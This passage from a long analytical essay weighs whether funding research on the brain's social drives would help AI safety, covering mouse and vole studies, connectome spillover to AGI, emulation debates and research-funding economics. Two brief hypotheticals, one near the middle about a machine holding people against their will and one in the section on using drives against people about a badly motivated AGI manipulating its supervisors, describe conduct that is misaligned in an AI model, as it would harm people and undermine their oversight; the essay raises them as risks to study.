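after a day alone: new need = old need + ½ × (1 − old need)

after ten minutes of touch: new need = ½ × old need

The one-half rates are invented, but they fit the main observations. After five days alone the need is about 0.97, close to its limit, and an hour of touch reduces it to about 0.02.

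The rule also needs a reward. Isolation neurons are unpleasant to activate and quiet during contact, while reunion neurons are pleasant to activate, and their activity didn't increase with longer isolation. So a simple reward function would be:

alone: reward = −10 × need

touching: reward = 2

The 10 and the 2 are invented too. The mouse's incentive to seek or keep company is the difference between the two rewards, or 2 + 10 × need.

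| Days alone | Need | Incentive at the start of the reunion | After ten minutes | After an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 10.8 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 11.7 | 6.8 | 2.2 |

After an hour the incentive is low, and food or sleep can easily outweigh it. This matches the experiment, in which mice sought company eagerly at first and gradually lost interest.

Many other formulas would fit equally well, such as one in which the need grows at a steady rate until it reaches a ceiling. To find the right one, researchers would have to measure the rebound at many more times and interrupt the isolation with visits of different lengths.

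The recordings also don't show where the brain stores the need. The isolation neurons go quiet within moments of a reunion, but the mouse keeps seeking contact for much longer, so their activity can't be the need itself. Liu and colleagues think these neurons may affect the need by acting on cells that release peptides, or by changing the strength of synapses. An engineer can store the need as a number in memory without knowing how a mouse stores it, but knowing would help to show what makes the need rise and fall.

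The size of the penalty compared with other rewards is also unknown. Researchers could let a hungry mouse choose between food and a companion after different periods alone, and see how long she has to be alone before she chooses the companion. They would also have to test whether the penalty causes learning, because a reward function in Byrnes's sense has to change what a mouse does later. The chamber tests only show where she goes while the light is activating her neurons.

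Males may respond differently from females to short social isolation. Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) found in *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* that its effect depends on the animal's sex and on the context.

More important for AI safety, this drive makes the mouse want company but doesn't make her care about others. The rule doesn't make her better off when her companion is better off. A machine with this drive would want people near it and might keep them there against their will.

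### A mating circuit that depends on touch

A second study, *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating* (Salay, Tsao and Anderson, 2025), comes from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech. Its co-author Doris Tsao leads Astera's neuroscience programme. When the researchers activated certain neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice, a male would sing even if he was alone, but he tried to mount only when he touched something, whether a female, another male, a ball or a toy mouse. Numbing his face stopped the mounting, but cutting his whiskers didn't.

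The team then looked for where the brain combines the drive with touch. They held males still while a robotic arm touched them with objects, and recorded from 2,300 cells in nine regions. In one small nucleus of the thalamus, about 40 per cent of the cells responded more strongly to drive and touch together than to either alone, compared with roughly 5 to 15 per cent in the other regions. In most of these cells, the response to both was larger than the sum of the two separate responses. For example, if touch alone adds 4 signals a second and the drive alone adds 2, one of these cells might add 20 when both are present, rather than 6.

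The hypothalamic neurons inhibit local cells that would otherwise inhibit the combining cells, so touch signals from the face can activate the combining cells strongly. Salay and colleagues report that the combining cells are essential for mounting and that activating them can promote it. The combination is closer to drive × touch than to drive + touch, because touch on the face shouldn't make a mouse with no sexual drive start mounting.

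This study supports Byrnes's guess that inborn social circuits use crude cues, since a ball was enough to trigger mounting. It also complicates his map of the brain, because he places the thalamus on the learning side. A donor who paid for wiring maps of only the hypothalamus and brainstem would miss the thalamic cells that combine the two signals. The rule is also less useful than the rule for company as a model for a reward function, because it describes when a mouse acts but not what rewards him for it.

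### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

Researchers often study attachment in prairie voles, which form long-lasting pairs. They test for a bond by letting a vole choose between its mate and a stranger. For decades, the evidence suggested that the bond depended on oxytocin. According to the review *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, females that received oxytocin in the brain came to prefer a partner over a stranger, and a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor prevented this. Females with extra oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a reward area within the striatum, were more affectionate to their partners. Another review, *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, adds that prairie voles have more of these receptors in reward areas than montane voles, which don't form exclusive pairs.

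Berendzen and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, removed the receptor by editing the genes of vole embryos. They bred three separate lines, so an accident in one is unlikely to explain the results. Males and females without the receptor still preferred their mates to strangers in more than one version of the test. They also cared for their young, and mothers raised many of their pups to weaning. UCSF's *Fresh Questions About Oxytocin as the ‘Love Hormone’ Behind Pair Bonding* (2023) reports that the mothers produced less milk, and that the work overturned a view scientists had held for 30 years.

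Voles can form a bond without the oxytocin receptor, but the receptor seems to influence how the bond begins. A later paper, *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, reports that females without the receptor were less friendly to unfamiliar males at first and had less activity in the nucleus accumbens, but still became more affectionate towards their partners. Males without it investigated unfamiliar females more than usual.

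At least two explanations could reconcile the drug experiments with the gene experiments. The edited voles never had the receptor, so their brains may have developed another way to bond. This is plausible because, as the review *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* explains, oxytocin helps shape circuits early in life. Alternatively, the drugs may have affected other receptors too. Vasopressin is closely related to oxytocin, and blocking one of its receptors in males also prevents them from forming a partner preference. Removing the oxytocin receptor only in adult voles would help distinguish between these explanations.

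The vole result is also a reason for caution about the mouse study. Liu and colleagues also used a receptor-blocking drug, the same kind of evidence that misled people about voles. Their case is stronger because they also switched the oxytocin cells on and off directly, but those cells may release other signals besides oxytocin. Since the voles' bond survives the loss of the receptor, researchers can't assume that one molecule corresponds to one drive. If several mechanisms support a bond, researchers will have to understand more of them before they can write a rule for it.

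### Laboratory-years per drive

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much work it takes to understand one drive, but the mouse study allows a rough one. In 2018, Dulac's laboratory published the cell atlas that the study used. The preprint came out in May 2023, and the final article followed in February 2025. If the project started soon after the atlas, it took five to seven years. The article has 18 authors, most of whom probably worked on it part of the time. If they did the work of three or four full-time researchers, the total is 15 to 28 researcher-years, or about one and a half to three years of work for a laboratory of ten people.

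The project described two types of cell, so each type took roughly 8 to 14 researcher-years, compared with the two assumed earlier for each type in the atlas. At this rate, 80 types would take 600 to 1,100 researcher-years instead of 160.

Getting from these findings to a reliable rule would require measuring how fast the need grows, testing males, comparing the drive with hunger and fear, and finding out what animals learn from the signal. If that means three more projects of the same size, one drive would take 6 to 11 laboratory-years. The work can take much longer. If all the laboratories studying bonding in voles since the early 1990s add up to one laboratory working full time, they have spent about 30 laboratory-years, and there is still no agreed account.

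The table shows how many laboratories it would take to finish in ten years, at three possible costs.

| Cost of one circuit | 30 circuits | 300 circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 laboratory-years (finding the cells) | 6 laboratories | 60 laboratories |
| 10 laboratory-years (working out the rule) | 30 laboratories | 300 laboratories |
| 30 laboratory-years (a hard case, like bonding) | 90 laboratories | 900 laboratories |

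If a few dozen circuits produce the social drives, 30 laboratories could plausibly work out their rules in a decade. The present method can't realistically do the same for hundreds of circuits unless each one becomes much cheaper to study.

Some of the work could go faster. Liu and colleagues had to cross a genetically modified line into the sociable strain for more than nine generations before they could label its active neurons. At about ten weeks a generation, that took nearly two years. A central facility could do this breeding in advance for many laboratories. The team also scored most of the behaviour in its videos by hand, and software could do much of that. Broad searches like the one with the robotic arm can test several regions at once.

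Circuits might also resemble each other, so that understanding one makes the next easier to understand. Liu and colleagues note that the pair of opposing cell groups they studied is strikingly similar to the circuits for hunger, thirst and sleep. That is mild evidence against Chen and Macosko's view that researchers can't count on shared principles in the steering subsystem. However, the mating circuit has a different design.

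Inventing good tests would be harder to speed up. The isolation study worked because researchers can easily give or take away company and measure how long two mice spend together. They would need a similarly clear test for sympathy, one that rules out the possibility that the animal is only trying to stop an unpleasant noise. There may be no usable test for pride or guilt in mice.

Even a complete set of rules for mice might be a poor guide to people. The mice judged company mainly by touch, whereas a phone call can make a person less lonely. Many cell types in the human hypothalamus also have no clear match in mice. The oxytocin system differs even between two species of vole, so researchers would have to check each rule in people before relying on it.

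## Whether the same research would also speed up AGI

Research on drives could help people build brain-like AGI sooner. The fourth premise is that this spillover is much smaller than the help to safety. Byrnes grants that even the mapping project he would most like to see would have some spillover. He explains why he thinks the project is worth it in a comment exchange on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

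Byrnes thinks builders hardly need a good reward function to build AGI. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly study how to make a program pursue whatever reward it is given and ignore what the reward should be, so progress on that question might never happen unless somebody pushes for it. He contrasts this with a mistake he has complained about for years, in which a safety researcher publishes a discovery because safe AGI requires it, without noticing that any AGI would require it. Somebody would have published it before AGI arrived anyway, so the researcher has only brought AGI closer.

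### What a map of the cortex records

Byrnes's other argument concerns wiring maps. He compares the connections in a cortex with the weights of a trained artificial network. A programmer writes a fairly short learning rule, and training then sets the values of millions or billions of weights. Someone who copies the weights gets what the network has learned but only indirect evidence of the rule.

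For example, after three tries at eating all ten berries, the creature's estimate for that act is 8.75. An anatomist who could read this number off its synapses, and who knew that the reward was 10, still couldn't tell which learning rule produced it. The program's actual rule, which moves the estimate halfway towards the reward each time, gives 8.75 after three tries, but a rule that moves it seven-eighths of the way gives 8.75 after one. To tell them apart, the anatomist would need the estimate before and after a try. Byrnes says that a connectome "gives you a snapshot, not a learning trajectory". Researchers destroy a brain to map it, so they can't take a second snapshot of the same animal.

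The inborn wiring of the hypothalamus and brainstem is much closer to what researchers want to know. For example, a fibre from cells that detect crying to cells that lower reward is part of an animal's reward rule, whatever the animal has learned.

Byrnes also thinks a bigger map would reveal little new about the cortex, because a whole-brain project is very unlikely to measure anything about a patch of cortex that some small laboratory hadn't measured long ago. By contrast, he counts a few thousand distinct groups of neurons in the steering subsystem, and says a handful of laboratories carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. He wants wiring maps because they could show which groups to study first.

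Cortical wiring can reasonably be compared to trained weights, but part of it is inborn. Genes influence which layers connect to which and where dopamine goes, much as a programmer chooses a network's architecture before training starts. *Semiparametric spectral modeling of the Drosophila connectome* (2017) treats a connectome as a record of past experience, including genetics. A map of the cortex would show both learned and inborn wiring. Architecture matters a great deal in AI, so the inborn part is the most likely source of spillover.

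The learned part would be hard to read in any case. *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* (2021) examines whether someone who knows a network's connections could recover the patterns stored in it. Noise is a central difficulty because real wiring maps give only rough estimates of connection strengths.

### Cases in which wiring taught researchers about learning

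Researchers have learned something about the brain's learning rules from its wiring, and the cerebellum is the classic example. Each of its output cells, called Purkinje cells, receives a huge number of weak inputs and one very powerful one, the climbing fibre. David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed from this arrangement that the climbing fibre carries a teaching signal that changes the weak inputs active at the time. But Marr expected those inputs to get stronger and Albus expected them to get weaker. The anatomy couldn't settle which was right, and experiments on living tissue were needed to show that they weaken.

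This counts against a strong version of Byrnes's claim. Two theorists used a wiring diagram, crude by today's standards, to work out where learning probably happens and what drives it, but the diagram didn't give them the learning rule.

The fly's mushroom body, its centre for learning about smells, has a similar layout. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) tests much more exactly what its wiring reveals, using a computer model built from the adult fly's connectome. The model has 5,177 Kenyon cells, which represent smells, 96 output neurons and 323 dopamine cells, of which 307 signal reward and 16 punishment. When a Kenyon cell is active and dopamine arrives at an output neuron, the synapse between the two cells weakens. The model learned sixty smells in turn, each randomly paired with reward or punishment, and Liu then tested how many it remembered.

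Liu repeated this with scrambled versions of the wiring, using 200 combinations of seven quantities that the map leaves open.

| What Liu scrambled | Result |
|---|---|
| The separation between reward and punishment dopamine | Real wiring was better in 88% of the combinations with which it learned well, and never worse |
| Which smell inputs reach which Kenyon cells | No clear difference in 99% of combinations |
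| Which output neurons the Kenyon cells contact | Real wiring was 0.09 better or 0.09 worse, depending on how Liu set the open quantities |

In the last comparison, one of the open quantities was the mix of Kenyon cells that respond to a smell. With the mix that imaging of real flies suggests, the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all, so the model must be wrong somewhere. The robust finding, that reward and punishment need separate channels, is useful but simple, and an AI programmer could have tried it without studying flies. Most importantly, Liu had to put the learning rule into the model by hand.

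Maps of the mouse cortex have also contributed to theories of learning. *A dynamic connectome supports the emergence of stable computational function* (2017) describes a simulated network that learns from rewards while its synapses constantly appear and disappear. The network learned best when a fairly large share of that change was unrelated to the neurons' activity, about the same share that biologists had measured. A single snapshot can provide such a measurement because one neuron sometimes makes two synapses onto the same branch of another, and both have experienced the same signals. If activity alone determined their size, they should match, so the differences between them indicate how much of the change is random. This measurement is useful for understanding learning, but it is only one number about noise, and it doesn't require a map of a whole brain.

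The project best placed to reveal more about how the cortex learns was the mapping of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, because the US programme behind it aimed to improve AI. According to the McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2025), the tissue contains more than half a billion synapses, and the team also recorded neural activity in the same mouse. But the strongest recent evidence about the cortex's learning rule came from Mark Harnett's laboratory, which observed living mice as they learned.

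So Byrnes is mostly right about a single map, but his argument is weaker if maps become cheap. A laboratory able to afford forty small maps of cortex could train twenty mice on a task, leave twenty untrained, and compare the two groups. The comparison would partly replace the missing second snapshot, so a programme that made mapping much cheaper would weaken the asymmetry Byrnes uses to justify it.

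### Fly wiring inside AI programs

Some researchers skip the theory and use a connectome directly in an AI system. In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) froze the wiring of a fly larva's brain, about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, and trained only the layers that feed images in and read answers out. The system recognised 98 per cent of handwritten digits and 58 per cent of small colour photographs in ten categories. A comparison network with a frozen random middle section scored 97 and 52 per cent.

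These tests are easy by the standards of modern AI. The comparison network also wasn't a scrambled copy of the fly's wiring, so any network with loops could have the same advantage. The system did better at chess puzzles than a standard network of the same size, but it beat a much larger one only when Yu and colleagues added a search through possible moves.

*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that borrows principles from the adult fly's visual system without copying its connections. For example, it has separate channels for light and dark, and loops that process an image repeatedly. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories of photograph, a large version got 66.25 per cent right with 3.7 million weights. ResNet18, a common network from the previous decade, got 69.25 per cent with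 11.7 million. The fly-inspired network saved memory, but it was less accurate and needed about four times as many calculations per image.

The fly's wiring does look well suited to a fly. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026), a model restricted to the measured synapses performed best on visual tasks when compared with randomised networks that were similarly economical with wiring. But a simulated network doesn't need to save physical wire, and Liu's results show that comparisons between real and scrambled wiring can depend on how researchers tune the models.

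The direct gains so far are small and far from the frontier of AI, but some researchers hope for more. Yu and colleagues want to move on to larger connectomes, eventually the human one, to build "increasingly intelligent and capable AI". Wang, in *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, proposes a computing platform that combines connectomes with cell types and learns many cognitive tasks, to reach mental abilities that AI still lacks.

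### How a deep-brain project could still help AGI builders

Whole-brain maps include the cortex, so anyone could use them to study it, and there is demand for such data. Flourish, a company that wants to imitate the cortex's design, has raised $500 million, a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Another investor, the fund Catalio, employs someone who co-wrote *Biological Processing Units*. If Byrnes is right, a map of the whole mouse brain would teach Flourish little about the cortex that isn't already in the literature. But the company may know its needs better than he does, and one of its neuroscientists has said that it wants data at several scales to help find the brain's core algorithm.

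A project that maps only the hypothalamus could still help people map the cortex, because microscopes and software work on any tissue. According to the McGovern Institute, the fly connectome team used CAVE, a program for correcting errors in traced neurons, to let volunteers and paid proofreaders work on the map together, and it has become an essential tool for the whole field. Prices would also fall for everyone if a donor's money brought them down. At Wellcome's prices for proofreading, a sum the size of Flourish's $500 million would cover 12 to 36 cubic millimetres. At the running cost in the IFP proposal, about $40,000 per cubic millimetre, it would map 12,500 cubic millimetres, or 25 whole mouse brains. A fall in price on that scale is probably the largest source of spillover, and the donor can't prevent it by choosing which tissue to map.

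Some drives may also make a learner more capable, and curiosity is the clearest case. Suppose the berry-eating creature, under its second reward function, always repeats the act with the higher estimate. If it happens to eat all ten berries first, it scores 2, and its estimate for eating rises from 0 to 1. The estimate for sharing is still 0, so the creature never tries sharing or learns that sharing scores 5. A curiosity bonus could add 2 points to the estimate for any act the creature hasn't tried. Sharing would then count as 2 against 1 for eating, so the creature would try it. The estimate for sharing would rise to 2.5, which is higher than the estimate for eating, so the creature would keep sharing without the bonus.

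Programmers already use bonuses of this kind, so the brain's version would help them only if it were much better than theirs. Social drives could contribute too, since a machine that enjoyed human attention might learn faster from people, as children seem to. But Byrnes's example of high-functioning sociopaths suggests that the main social drives aren't essential to intelligence.

The brainstem is involved in learning as well as reward. The climbing fibres that carry teaching signals to the cerebellum start in a brainstem structure called the inferior olive, and many of the brain's dopamine cells are in the brainstem too. A complete map of the brainstem would therefore include the sources of two of the brain's main teaching signals. It would show the inputs to these sources, which safety researchers need to know, but also something about how the sources are organised, which could help people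 build AGI.

### The dispute over emulation

Better maps would also bring whole brain emulation closer. An emulation is a computer program that copies a particular brain well enough to think and act as that person would over long periods. Byrnes would welcome an emulation that arrived before other kinds of AGI, because its motives would be human and people would know roughly what to expect. He doubts that this will happen. Researchers who understood the brain well enough to emulate it would already know enough to build AGI, which is easier, and somebody would do that first. But if human connectomes were already available by then, emulation might come almost as soon as AGI, and with secrecy and luck its builders might have a few years without rivals. He now speaks of a bare-bones human connectome in about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short or the technology disappoints.

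*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* agrees that a true emulation would be very helpful but argues that the research leading to it is dangerous. Long before researchers can copy a whole brain, they will be able to copy parts of one, such as a mouse's cortex. Someone else could then scale that part up many times and train it with ordinary machine learning. Most of the benefit comes only at the very end, when the copy is human enough to trust, while the danger starts much earlier. The post puts the harmful stretch at anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the way. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data would make matters worse, since the result would become more capable without becoming more human. The post also calls it implausible that one secret project could go all the way without leaks, because it would take too many years and too many people.

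Byrnes agrees that a project to create human emulations would be dangerous in this way, but he doesn't think connectomics has to be. He thinks copying a brain without understanding it is impractical, and points out that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor in a chip. He also argues that a rough copy that can't learn anything new would add little to language models, which are already good at applying what people know. The post's writer partly accepts the exception for connectomics, but thinks publishing a mouse connectome would probably make it significantly easier to build a dangerous partial copy.

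They also disagree about how far to trust the argument that slightly faster AI is worth accepting in return for much more safety. Many people in AI safety have made this argument, and the results have often been bad. The post's writer concludes that good cases may exist but funders can't reliably tell them from bad ones. Byrnes thinks people have to assess each case, since even basic theoretical work on alignment could speed up AGI a little. The post's writer wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause on AGI to 28 years in exchange for an extra 0.1 per cent chance of solving alignment within ten years, but adds that these numbers may be unfair to the other side. No such pause exists now, which makes Byrnes's position more attractive than it would be if governments agreed on one.

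Others think emulation will matter little in either direction. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI, and they aren't obviously more trustworthy. It estimates that a $100 million investment would reduce the risk by 0.3 basis points per billion dollars, or about 3 in a million in total. That figure comes from a very simple calculation, but emulation does look remote. Asimov Press reports that only a few hundred researchers worldwide work on it, and the McGovern Institute quotes a researcher who says there is no scientific consensus on how accurate a copy would have to be.

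A donor deciding whether to fund a map of a mouse's hypothalamus can mostly ignore emulation, because nobody could make a thinking copy from that tissue. The worry about partial copies applies much more to a published map of a whole mouse brain, and it would grow with each species closer to humans.

### Using drives against people

Detailed knowledge of human drives could also help someone manipulate people. A tunnel lined with fake fur partly satisfied isolated mice's need for company. If researchers found the cues that make a human brain treat something as a friend, a company could build them into a product so that lonely customers became attached to it. A badly motivated AGI could read the same papers and use them to manipulate its supervisors. The research would make that AGI more dangerous, though no easier to build.

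The added risk is probably modest for simple cues, because casinos and app designers have learned by trial and error how to hold people's attention, and a machine that talks to millions of people could do the same. The risk would be larger for drugs or brain stimulation that act directly on trust or attachment, which are hard to find by trial and error. Mouse studies add less to this risk than human studies, but safety researchers need the human results most.

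### Four designs and what a grant could require

The table gives rough judgements of how much each kind of project would help people it isn't meant to help.

| Project | Help to AGI builders | Main reason | Help to manipulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell atlas of the hypothalamus and brainstem | Very small | It shows no wiring, and atlases of the mouse cortex already exist | Small, but larger with human tissue, where it could suggest drug targets |
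| Targeted wiring map | Small with existing machines, moderate if it makes mapping much cheaper | The circuits are mostly inborn, but the tools work on any tissue | Small |
| Whole-brain wiring map | Moderate | It includes the cortex, and it depends on a large fall in price | Small |
| Peptide and behaviour studies | Very small | Each study concerns one drive, and recording cells in a living hypothalamus reveals little about the cortex | Largest, if the subjects are people |

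The IFP proposal criticizes existing wiring maps for leaving out the deep structures most relevant to reward and sociality. That is a good reason to map those structures, but it doesn't by itself justify mapping the cortex again. Byrnes, who says he played some role in creating the proposal, would reply that mapping the cortex as well does little harm.

The simplest limit a funder could write into a grant is to pay only for tissue from the hypothalamus and brainstem. The project would then lose most of the evidence about how learned ideas reach inborn circuits, though a label injected into the striatum could still show some of it. Excluding the dopamine cells as well would be a mistake, because without them nobody could tell a circuit that produces a reward from one that produces a reflex.

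The grant could instead restrict the questions researchers study, for example by funding work on how the brain calculates a reward but not on how that reward changes the cortex. This would harm the science less, but researchers could not check whether the animal actually learns anything from a signal that looks like a reward. Allowing simple behavioural tests of learning would solve most of that problem.

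If a funder pays to map a whole brain, the team could trace and publish the deep regions first and hold back its images of the cortex for, say, five years. Scientists who study diseases of the cortex would have to wait, and the cortical map would be less accurate because volunteers and outside laboratories couldn't help correct it. Public funders also often insist on open data. Holding back the cortex until someone has published a tested rule for a social drive would fit the aim better than a fixed date, but it would give everyone waiting for the data a reason to declare success early. The IFP plan, by contrast, provides an online viewer that AI laboratories can search in the third year.

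The price of mapping is the hardest thing to control with a grant. A funder could pay for time on existing microscopes instead of developing cheaper ones, and have people trace a few thousand neurons by hand. This would keep spillover low, but researchers would stay close to the present pace of ten cell groups a year, the problem Byrnes wants wiring maps to solve. A donor who accepts his view of the cortex can reasonably pay for cheaper microscopes, but one who doubts it would do better to fund experiments with living animals and theorists who can turn the results into rules.

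## Whether extra funding could change which comes first

A donor can pay for equipment and staff within a year, but discoveries usually take longer. The fifth premise is that extra funding would still bring forward an understanding of social drives soon enough to matter. Nobody can test this directly, because that would require running the next thirty years of neuroscience twice with different budgets. But a simple model shows which facts the answer depends on, and economists have measured some of them in other fields.

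### A model of the timing

Suppose neuroscientists would need T more years to understand the social drives at the present budget, and a donor multiplies that budget by k. If progress kept pace with money, doubling the budget would halve the time. In practice researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for results that money can't hurry. The model therefore includes a number e, between 0 and 1, for how strongly progress responds to money. The speed of research rises by a factor of kᵉ, so:

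new time = T ÷ kᵉ

When e is 1, doubling the money doubles the speed, and when e is 0, money makes no difference. The table uses illustrative values of 30 years for T and 15 years for the cortex, so the gap starts at 15 years. It shows what happens if the donor doubles the budget, with and without a spillover that brings the cortex forward by one year.

| | e = 0.5 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drives understood after | 21.2 years | 26.1 years |
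| The gap, with the cortex at 15 years | 6.2 years | 11.1 years |
| The gap, with the cortex at 14 years | 7.2 years | 12.1 years |
| Budget that would close the gap, with the cortex at 15 years | 4 times the present one | 32 times |
| Budget that would close the gap, with the cortex at 14 years | 4.6 times | 45 times |

Doubling the budget narrows the gap in every case but never closes it. The spillover to AGI builders cancels about a ninth of the benefit when e is 0.5 and a quarter when e is 0.2, so a donor who expects money to work slowly should worry more about it.

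We can see which input matters most by starting from a middle case and changing one input at a time. In the middle case, the budget doubles, e is 0.35, and the spillover is one year, which leaves a gap of 9.5 years.

| Input | Range | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| Time the drives would take at the present budget | 20 to 40 years | 1.7 to 17.4 years |
| Time the cortex would take without spillover | 10 to 20 years | 14.5 to 4.5 years |
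| Size of the new budget | 1.5 to 4 times the present one | 12.0 to 4.5 years |
| e | 0.2 to 0.5 | 12.1 to 7.2 years |
| Spillover | 0 to 2 years | 8.5 to 10.5 years |

The two inputs with the most influence are the difficulties of the two problems, and a donor can't change either. The difficulty of understanding the drives is also the least certain input, since nobody knows whether a few dozen circuits produce them or several hundred. Among the inputs that determine what the money buys, e is very important. If the field's budget is doubled, raising e from 0.2 to 0.5 has the same effect as leaving e at 0.2 and increasing the budget to nearly six times its present size.

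### How strongly research responds to money

The closest thing to a measurement of e comes from studies of economic growth, which compare how much new knowledge countries or industries produce with what they spend on research. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. It also found some evidence of publication bias, so the true figure may be lower. Estimates were higher in studies that measured resources by the number of researchers.

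An average for whole economies may be too pessimistic for a small field. The steering subsystem has thousands of little-studied groups of neurons, so two laboratories are unlikely to pick the same one by accident.

*Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) suggests how e changes as a field grows. It models a research project as a problem with several possible solutions, each of which may fail. In one example there are ten approaches, each with a one in five chance of working, so the chance that at least one works is 89 per cent. If each takes a year, researchers who try one at a time and stop when one works will finish after 4.5 years on average. The average falls to 2.5 years if they try two at a time and 1.3 if they try five. Trying all ten at once takes only a year, but they pay for all ten approaches instead of an average of 4.5.

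Doubling from one approach at a time to two corresponds to an e of about 0.85, while doubling from five to ten corresponds to about 0.4. So extra funding should have the most effect in a field that has very little, and work on the algorithms of social drives is probably such a field.

Scherer's model also assumes that a single attempt takes at least a year, however much money is spent. The minimum for research on social drives is much longer. Dulac's laboratory needed five to seven years to get from a cell atlas to a published account of one mouse drive, and researchers can't measure how a need grows until somebody has found the cells involved. Two such rounds, one after the other, would take at least a decade, however many laboratories took part. Scherer adds that researchers who try approaches side by side can't learn from earlier attempts. He still thinks this can be worthwhile if the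 benefits of success are large enough, as proponents of the funding believe they are for AI safety.

There is little direct evidence on whether spending more speeds up a single project. *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) examined the relation between speed and cost for twenty-nine product innovations, but it relied on managers' estimates and covered companies that already knew what they wanted to make.

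An e of 0.5 seems a plausible hope for the first doubling of a small field, but an estimate nearer 0.2 is safer for a tenfold increase.

### The price of changing a scientist's subject

Byrnes wants more people who are talented at algorithms to work on drives, but most of them now study something else. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated what it costs to get scientists to change topics. He studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. To isolate the effect of the money, he compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH budget.

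The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years. Myers also looked at who entered each competition and how far the topic was from their earlier work. He inferred that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million before changing direction by 30 per cent, a common size of change in his data. None of the usual NIH grants pays that much.

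Spending the IFP proposal's whole $150 million on $4 million grants would shift the research of about 37 scientists by that much. The money would pay for research, but after five years many of them might return to their old subjects.

When scientists decide whether to apply for a grant, how close its topic is to their earlier work matters far more than the size of the award. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top one per cent for similarity to the topic had about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. A laboratory that already studies hunger or mating in mice would therefore cost much less to recruit than a theorist of the cortex. But it would probably produce more experiments of the kind the field already has, when the field lacks people who can turn results into an algorithm.

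Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, did find that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. A donor could also avoid the problem by funding doctoral students and young researchers, who have less to give up. Myers knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. A donor who wants theorists to switch from the cortex to the hypothalamus and brainstem could offer one, but it would need to last longer than the usual five years.

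### Whether maps bring later discoveries forward

In the model, money pays for more of the same research. But a map could make everyone's later research faster, even after the funding ends. Economists have tested whether other kinds of map do this.

Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, studied how Landsat, NASA's satellite mapping programme, affected the search for gold. NASA meant to photograph all the land on Earth, but the satellites' tape recorders failed and clouds spoiled many images. As a result, some places got a usable map years before others, for reasons that had little to do with gold. Nagaraj divided the land into 9,493 blocks and compared them over time. The chance that a firm would report a major discovery in a given block in a given year was about 0.19 per cent, and mapping raised it by roughly 0.15 percentage points, almost doubling it. A second method,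 which used the cloudiness of each region, gave a far larger effect, but he acknowledged that the method might be unsuitable.

The extra discoveries appeared about seven years after a block was mapped. If a brain map followed the same pattern, the donor would wait five years for the map and seven more for its first effect, and research would then run at double speed. Of the 30 years of work on drives, 12 would be done at the old speed and the other 18 would take nine, for a total of 21 years. Permanently doubling the budget would save about as much time if e were 0.5. Even if the map also doubled the speed of research on the cortex, that research would finish only a year and a half sooner, because most of it would be done by the twelfth year.

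The comparison with gold is generous, because a driller knows at once what has come up, while researchers who find an interesting circuit still have to work out what it computes. Nagaraj also found that the effect was almost three times as strong in places whose laws and institutions supported mining. By analogy, a map of the hypothalamus would help more in a field that already had many laboratories ready to follow it up.

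Maps of cancer genomes offer an example closer to biology. Kao (2023), in *Charted Territory*, gathered 168 large studies that catalogued the mutations in tumours and linked the mutations to clinical trials between 2004 and 2016. When a study reported that a gene was mutated in a certain cancer, private investment in trials for that combination rose by 66 per cent, and total investment by 46 per cent. Mutations that drive the disease had a larger effect than ones that only accompany it. Kao roughly estimates that $2 billion of mapping leads to four extra drugs. But she measured trials, which firms start in the hope of profit. Firms don't expect to profit from finding the rule behind sympathy, although some might follow up a map of the hypothalamus or brainstem to treat autism or depression.

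Openness also seems to matter. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2013) compared genes that the public Human Genome Project sequenced first with genes that a private company, Celera, sequenced first. Celera restricted the use of its genes for up to two years, until the public project had sequenced them again. Later research and product development on those genes was 20 to 30 per cent lower, and the effect lasted well after the restrictions ended. In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) found that easier access to Landsat satellite images greatly increased the amount and quality of research. These results are a reason to publish maps of the deep brain immediately. They also suggest that a funder who held back images of the cortex for a few years could slow work on it even after releasing them.

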